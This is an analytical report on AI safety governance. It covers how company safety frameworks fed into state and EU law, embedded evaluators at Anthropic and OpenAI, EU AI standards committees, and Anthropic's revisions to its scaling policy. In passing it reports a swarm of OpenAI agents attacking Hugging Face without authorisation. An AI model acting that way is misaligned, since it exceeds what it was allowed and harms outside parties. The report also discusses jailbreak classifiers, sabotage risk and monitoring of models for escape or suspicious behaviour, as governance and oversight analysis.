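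According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November 2026 essay also opposes broad federal pre-emption and presents his five principles for legislation as a minimum. The leaked draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law, fits less well with that position. But Anthropic has spent money to defend state laws that apply to it, which a company would have no reason to do if it had published its policy only to keep lawmakers away.

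### Did company frameworks displace stricter rules?

Critics of this history can point to the stricter requirements that California and New York dropped between 2024 and 2025. Lawmakers in both states kept the part that leading companies were already doing voluntarily. California's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and reasonable care, while SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that banned releasing any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's, with no such ban and fines a tenth as large.

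Maxwell and colleagues' theory of pre-emption predicts this pattern. Frameworks also gave governors a respectable alternative to a ban. Governors could sign a weaker law and still say they had regulated frontier AI.

Defenders reply that the frameworks gave lawmakers practices that companies had already tried. Legislators who require something no company has done risk writing a rule that is impossible to follow or easy to evade. In 2023 nobody knew whether a developer could test for weapons-related abilities on a schedule or run strong filters on a commercial product. By 2025 Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards and, by its own account, found their costs reasonable.

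The charge of displacement also requires that a stricter law would otherwise have passed, and the evidence for that is mixed. SB 1047 passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature to become law. But his main stated objection was that the bill targeted the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. He did not argue that voluntary policies had made the bill unnecessary. SB 1047 also relied on safety protocols that companies would write themselves, so frameworks were part of both the stricter proposal and the weaker one.

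The EU provides the best evidence that a law built on company frameworks doesn't have to be weak. Its Code starts from the same kind of company document, but signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. This pause commitment is backed by the AI Act's fines, and it remained in place while four leading American companies weakened or abandoned theirs. The political setting seems to matter more than the law's starting point, and the American setting was hostile. In February 2026, Anthropic gave an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for relaxing its policy.

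Anthropic had hoped for more than transparency laws. It originally planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold to persuade governments and rivals to act together. It now says this largely failed because test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. Even an extensive laboratory trial on biological risks, which the company supported, was inconclusive. Lawmakers adopted the format of companies' safety frameworks without agreeing on when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

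Williams and Freund conclude that if acting alone is as futile as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pause commitment, the company should be pushing hard for regulation that binds everyone. They thought in early 2026 that its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Amodei's legislative principles of November partly answered this criticism.

### Embedded evaluators: a promise matched in a day

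The first frameworks took months to spread, but in September 2026 one company matched another's promise on the day it appeared. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps to slow AI development enough for safety work to catch up. Anthropic would take the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following the practices it claimed. The second step was coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination between governments worldwide.

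Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too. This is better evidence of influence than any similarity between frameworks, because Altman was publicly answering a specific proposal. But there was also a common cause, since both companies were looking for a response to the same kind of incident. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Altman said that the pace of development had been a main topic at OpenAI in the weeks before Amodei's essay.

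At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, and has no legal force. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much looser than Amodei's, since a company could keep it by hiring an auditor for a few weeks. The promise became less specific when more companies made it, as had happened with the frameworks after Seoul.

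Anthropic announced its first placement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, cannot see what the embedded team sees.

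The right to publish matters as much as access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was removed. But SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

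Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. Both companies had also earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. But METR has some bargaining power, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and so can more easily afford to refuse bad terms.

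A separate METR project gives an early idea of how redactions work in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The project began before the embedded placement, so it doesn't show how strictly Anthropic will redact the embedded team's reports.

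The evaluators disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A second opinion from someone who has seen the internal data is a real check on a decision companies usually make alone, even if readers can't inspect all the evidence.

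OpenAI launched its version on 16 November by signing agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, where they will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. They can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If he is right, the accord gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and could still widen the access.

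Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic worry about asking outsiders to verify safety claims. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An evaluator with full access can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but may understand the results no better than the company does.

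Regulators will soon have to decide how much access for outside evaluators is enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They propose a common way of describing types and levels of access, which would let regulators set their own standard. Without one, regulators may turn to the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have already negotiated, as California's lawmakers turned to the frameworks that companies had already written.

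## Standards bodies: who takes part and what they gain

Companies can also help write rules directly by sending staff to the committees that draft technical standards. The work is slow and mostly closed to the public, but in the EU a finished standard can make it much easier for companies to show that they comply with the law.

### How a committee makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI called SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) on AI in 2021. The members of all four bodies are national organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France.

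A standard starts as a proposal for a new project, which the national members must approve. A working group of experts then writes a draft. A convenor runs the group and an editor looks after the text. At ISO and IEC, a committee draft goes to the national members for comment before they vote on a later version. In Europe, the draft goes to a public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), anyone in a member country with a stake in the matter can comment at that point, even if they don't belong to their national organisation. The working group then resolves the comments, the national members hold a final vote, and the standard is published.

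A company has the most influence over a standard when drafting begins. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. He said that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so "Those who already have a policy can set the frame". A company can then send experts to defend its text and offer one of them as editor. It can also join the national committees that decide how each country votes, and a multinational can do so in every country where it has a branch.

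### Why a European standard matters

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or to decide who gets credit, but leaves most of the detail open. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without specifying how much risk that is. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to fill these gaps with standards, which the EU calls *harmonised standards*.

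The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law properly, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Companies can ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the standard's wording matters more than it would if an outside auditor checked it.

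JTC 21's first such standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has cited it and that companies following it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Article 17 deals only with quality management, so a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that its record-keeping, for instance, complies.

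The other standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them in 2025. In April of that year, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) gave the summer as the expected start of public consultation on drafts. By October the target was the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained two emergency measures. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well at the public enquiry could skip the final vote. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several standards were not expected until April 2027. The standard on logging, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, was still a draft in July 2026.

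The late standards were one of the stated reasons lawmakers postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

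Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of delaying the work on purpose. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, offers other explanations: the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Companies also have less to gain from stalling now, because the new compliance dates are fixed. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, although the Commission has been drafting guidelines as a fallback.

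### How ISO/IEC 42001 fared in Europe

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, shows how a company can shape a standard and the limits of that influence. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited the standard in SC 42 and the corresponding European project in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees said that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. If Europe had done so, companies that had already built their procedures around it would have had little more to do.

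The plan failed for two reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The two also define risk differently. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's definition, a company might have weighed harm to the people affected by its system against its own lost profits.

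JTC 21 instead went through the text line by line, keeping the international wording where it could and changing it where the Act required. The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by over a year. The resulting standard was EN 18286. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not give a company the presumption of conformity.

Holding the editor's post was therefore not enough to get the international standard accepted in Europe. The effort may still have been partly useful, because a company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can presumably reuse whatever the two standards have in common. European standards bodies have adopted other international texts more easily. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) counted 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by mid-2025, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC. But none gave a presumption of conformity with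 the AI Act, since EN 18286 was the first standard to do so. ISO and IEC documents seem to face much closer scrutiny when they are proposed as a way to comply with the law.

### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of committee members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whom other users clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. It also examined the membership lists that a few national committees publish, and interviewed more than ten people involved in the work.

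| Committee | People counted | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, members found online | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | – | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | – | – |

The 55% consists of 54 people from companies (38% of the sample) and 24 from consultancies (17%). Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so some may have worked for technology companies and others for clients with different aims.

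The sample is incomplete and may include fewer than half of the registered experts. The Commission put their number at more than 200, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says more than 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that the people it found differ from the rest, but consultants and employees of AI companies have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn that trade union officials and civil servants may not have. The investigation's main finding doesn't depend on the sample, though, because the Commission also says that industry has a majority.

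The figures give weaker support to the claim that a few American giants dominate. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter worked for American ones, and they made up only about one in ten of everyone in the sample. But the American members were more concentrated by company, since Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had one.

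The case for dominance rests mainly on the interviews. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the standards. Another expert recalled seven people from different countries making very similar points, who turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees also regularly lead at least three national delegations. Most of these accounts are anonymous and come from people willing to talk to a campaign group, but they describe influence that a count of members would not show.

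The Commission itself may not know who employs the experts. In January 2025 it said it could see the list of registered members, which gives each person's national organisation. That August it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, according to its later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the lack of public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's membership still needed attention. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to improve transparency.

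Closed meetings also make influence hard to trace, because outsiders can't see which company proposed a sentence in a working draft or who objected to it. By contrast, anyone can compare Anthropic's published policy with California's SB 53.

### Do expertise and national votes answer the criticism?

The Commission calls the industry majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. This is a good argument for a standard on logging, since the people who build AI systems know what the systems can record and what it would cost. It is much weaker for a standard on how much bias to tolerate in software that screens job applicants, because engineers can measure the bias but have no special authority to decide how much applicants should have to accept.

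Standards bodies have little experience with questions of fundamental rights. Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the bodies' role in the Act, describes a dilemma in which they either settle such questions themselves, which they arguably have no right to do, or seek consensus among groups whose interests conflict, which may be impossible.

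Defenders also point out that national organisations vote, not companies. The head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on. But as the table shows, business has a majority on the French, British and Dutch committees too. The unions, consumer groups and other bodies that the EU funds to represent the public in this work have no vote.

The emergency measures of October 2025 make early access to drafts more valuable. If a standard skips the final vote, CEN and CENELEC will hold comments from the public enquiry for the next version. A civil society group that first sees the text at the enquiry could therefore make a convincing objection too late to change the first version. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary and that working groups will see each draft before the enquiry. Several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine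 consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

Civil society has some influence. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The few independent experts on JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory they were making a difference. The Commission also has safeguards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard it considers inadequate, and the European Parliament or a member state can object even after the Commission has cited one.

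These checks are better at catching a standard that contradicts the AI Act than one that is merely weak. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was relatively easy to settle because the Act clearly uses a different idea of risk. Where the Act uses only the word "acceptable", a lenient standard is harder to reject.

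### What a participant gains

The clearest benefit of taking part is a standard that resembles what the company already does. Shrishak says that the closer a standard is to a company's internal policy, the more easily the company can comply. Under Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs, the same standard may also be expensive for competitors who organise their work differently.

A participant also learns what the rules will require before its competitors do, so it can start changing its product while the text is still a draft. Commission officials attend the meetings to explain the law, so the participant hears how regulators interpret it. Participants get these benefits even when they lose arguments over the text. Microsoft, for example, learned early about Europe's objections to ISO/IEC 42001, whether or not it agreed with them.

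Judging whether companies have captured the process requires separating what members learn from the influence they gain. Publishing drafts and minutes would spread the benefit to everyone if members gain mostly from what they learn. If they gain mostly from influence, publication would expose the problem but wouldn't remove it.

To separate the benefit of attending from that of influencing the text, a researcher could compare three groups of companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies that stayed away need 12 months to comply with a new standard, companies that attended without proposing any text need 9, and companies whose text the committee adopted need 7. Attending would then seem to save three months, and influencing the text another two. But a committee may adopt a company's text because the company already has the best procedures, in which case it would have complied quickly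 anyway. A fairer test would compare companies whose proposals were narrowly accepted with those whose proposals were narrowly rejected, but this would require minutes that the committees keep private.

Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation counted who was on the committees but did not measure whether their companies became more profitable or complied more cheaply. Even if a study found that members were more profitable, membership might not be the reason, because rich companies can more easily afford to take part.

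### What it costs

Most of the cost is staff time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and taking part in meetings is a full-time job. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and national organisations charge membership fees. An ETUC adviser said at a hearing that these fees keep non-commercial groups out, according to the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and other groups. New participants also have to learn a complicated procedure. One person from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, and was working alongside people with twenty years' experience.

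These costs are not a serious expense for Microsoft, but they could be for a start-up with thirty employees, which helps explain why large companies can have so much influence without anyone breaking the rules. In October 2026 the Commission proposed stronger duties on standards bodies to involve smaller companies, civil society and academics, and new transparency requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

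Large companies face other drawbacks. A company that proposes its own policy as the basis for a standard has to show it to the working group, which may include competitors. It also gives up control of the wording. Anthropic could remove the pause commitment from its own policy, but a company that dislikes a published standard has to persuade a committee to revise it. A company that helped write the standard will also find it harder to tell a customer or regulator that the requirements are unclear or impossible to meet.

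### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies that build the most capable models have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund it, and it publishes papers on testing and managing the risks of frontier models, such as a comparison of companies' thresholds for biological weapons. The six companies named here also scored highest in Wang and colleagues' audit of promises to the White House.

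A small group of similar companies can agree on a text much faster than national delegations can, and can discuss dangers that few outsiders have the data to study. But unions and consumer groups are not represented in the Forum, and no national organisation has to approve its papers. A company that follows one of these papers also gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

JTC 21's harmonised standards cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, while the Forum concentrates on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, which the EU addresses through its Code of Practice. This difference may be why Corporate Europe Observatory mentions employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon on JTC 21 but none from Anthropic or OpenAI, although its list is incomplete. A company concerned mainly with the law on frontier models has more reason to work on the Code.

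The Forum's ideas could still enter formal standards through members that belong to both bodies. Microsoft, for example, could propose wording from a Forum paper to a working group as its own contribution, and the public would probably never know the source. The Commission's October proposal might open a more direct route, because it would allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards developers contribute where the need is urgent or highly specialised, but it is unclear whether the Forum would qualify. The Forum's comparison of biological thresholds would also need rewriting, because it describes what companies' frameworks typically contain, and an auditor would need a requirement that a company could fail.

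## Insider accounts: what a published policy changes inside a company

A safety policy can change what people inside a company work on, but outsiders see little of this. Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account. According to Williams and Freund, he led development of the third version of Anthropic's policy. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, started advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

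Karnofsky knows about internal arguments and trade-offs that no outsider could have seen. But he works for Anthropic, spent a year arguing for the rewrite he describes, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. His account is most credible where it is awkward for him, as when he doubts security priorities he once promoted.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) introduced its policy as protocols for models that could cause large-scale devastation, either through misuse or by acting against their designers' intent. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was mostly about future models and did not change existing uses of Claude. The promise therefore placed little burden on Anthropic at first, and most of the burden would come later.

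Karnofsky gives three goals for policies of this kind. They should act as a *forcing function*, making an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. They should also test practices that lawmakers could later require, and help people agree on how dangerous AI systems are. He says a long voluntary pause was never a main goal, and that a company would work hard to meet its own standard, even if the commitment wasn't ironclad, because missing it in public would be embarrassing.

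Anthropic found some of its first rules hard to follow. It finished one round of tests three days late. It also left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step, so the results may have understated what the model could do. Tests in one area weren't designed to show the promised safety margin, which was room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model reached a threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy dropped the fixed margin and replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough below each threshold.

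Version 2.1, in March 2025, split the threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders, where the earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model's weights, and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak that worked for everyone. This may be correct, but relaxing a standard just before applying it invites suspicion that the company could not meet the old one.

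### What the policy got people to do

Karnofsky's best evidence that the policy acts as a forcing function is the set of classifiers that block weapons-related requests. He believes Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak on these subjects without something very like the policy. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic agrees that the policy gave it a reason to develop stronger safeguards.

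Getting the rest of the company to cooperate was harder. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate questions were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that sell Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous.

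This makes Karnofsky's claim more believable. Robust filters need many departments to do their part, and each has a reason to make a small exception. A publicly declared goal gave the people defending the filters something to cite. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Business reasons alone might still have led Anthropic to build good classifiers. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, or whether the researchers could have done something more useful with their time.

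The policy also led Anthropic to expand its security work across the company. It paid more attention to protecting its models' weights and put considerable effort into limiting how much data could leave its network (egress bandwidth control).

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it exposed weaknesses. Later, when colleagues proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Staff were using a published text to question decisions they had no power to forbid, which is close to what Christensen and colleagues' theory of aspirational talk predicts.

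Anthropic has also expanded its channel for reporting breaches of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would often be responsible for the decision in question. By 2026, they could also go to an executive who did not report to that officer, or to a board member if the complaint concerned the officer's own conduct. The board gets a quarterly update on the reports. Anthropic may tell the public about a serious confirmed breach but doesn't promise to, so outsiders can't judge how well the channel works.

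### What it distorted

Karnofsky thinks the same pressure sometimes pushed people towards the wrong work. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures that seemed important for ASL-3, especially the network limits, and he worries that it neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a less demanding reading, which he thinks the company probably met even without the network limits.

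The higher levels of the policy caused more trouble. Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but they were generally understood to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve it that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

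An unachievable target also puts pressure on risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

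On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. The company had not been facing an imminent pause, because the lower threshold required only that case and the ASL-3 security it already had. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what the documented case would have covered.

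Karnofsky's evidence on distorted assessments is particularly valuable because an outsider who read only the published conclusions would see a series of models that happened to fall below the line. But the evidence also supports the change he wanted. A critic could accept everything he says about the pressure and still conclude that Anthropic should have handed the decision to someone else instead of removing the consequences.

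### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives both for each threshold. Level 4 comes from a five-level security scale by RAND, an American research institute, and would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

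| Ability or use of the model | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps better-resourced teams make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Apply similar safeguards to more kinds of request and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near level 4 |
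| Has enough access and trust to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or greatly accelerates the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports that outsiders review | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, the company's own insiders and the AI itself |

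Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the measures in the right-hand column. This is a large change for the most dangerous models. Version 2.2 of its policy required at least ASL-4 security before Anthropic could train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, while version 3.0 requires it to research better security and report on it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. The second promise would not apply if even one of those competitors could not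 make the argument. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases and admits that it will often have too little information to tell whether the conditions are met. Karnofsky regards these commitments as a statement of intentions and expects them to have only small effects.

In exchange, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. One, the *Risk Report*, comes out every three to six months and covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal ones that pose significant extra risks. In it, Anthropic has to estimate the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and describe any changes to its safeguards. Anthropic also has to disclose when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

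The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Karnofsky explains that Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews and would have little recourse if a reviewer with access to secrets criticised it unreasonably. Anthropic has since gone beyond this requirement by giving METR employee-level access.

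The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic intends to grade itself on. They include outperforming the hundreds of outsiders in its rewards programme at finding jailbreaks, and using AI to check records of its own development work for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, the company had met two goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Starting a project is much easier than finishing it, so this is little evidence of whether the Roadmap will push the company to make progress. Anthropic did, however, replace the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

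Karnofsky admits nothing in the text forces a company to make these documents good. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on the weaker ones. He also expects more honest assessments now that an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause, though such a conclusion now also has fewer consequences.

### The escape clause becomes a reporting duty

METR included an escape clause in its 2023 introduction to these policies. If rivals' progress created unacceptable risks, a company that had exhausted its alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might continue building more powerful models. But it would have to tell its staff, board and the government that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

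Anthropic's clause was narrower at first. Version 2.0 broadened it, but the company promised that if it used the clause, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 reversed the arrangement. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and promises stricter safeguards only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The nearest equivalent to the old clause applies when risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly on the grounds that rivals are dangerous too. It must then report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic has kept much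 of the candour METR demanded but no longer treats the situation as an emergency.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some critics say Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding. These conversations are private and hard to check, but the published text supports the critics' reading. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company repeated this wording in 2025.

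Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He denies that it could revise the policy on a whim, since the change took about a year of work. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. He wishes the first version had not given it so strongly.

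Anthropic changed the policy under its general power to amend it, not under the escape clause, so the clause doesn't settle the dispute. Version 3.0 justifies the change with a scenario in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, but says this scenario "has not yet arisen". The power to amend makes the change legitimate under the company's own rules, but the change could still harm people who had joined the company or defended it in public because of the old wording. A promise that its author can amend is still worth something if the author amends it only for good reasons, so the dispute depends on how good Anthropic's reasons were.

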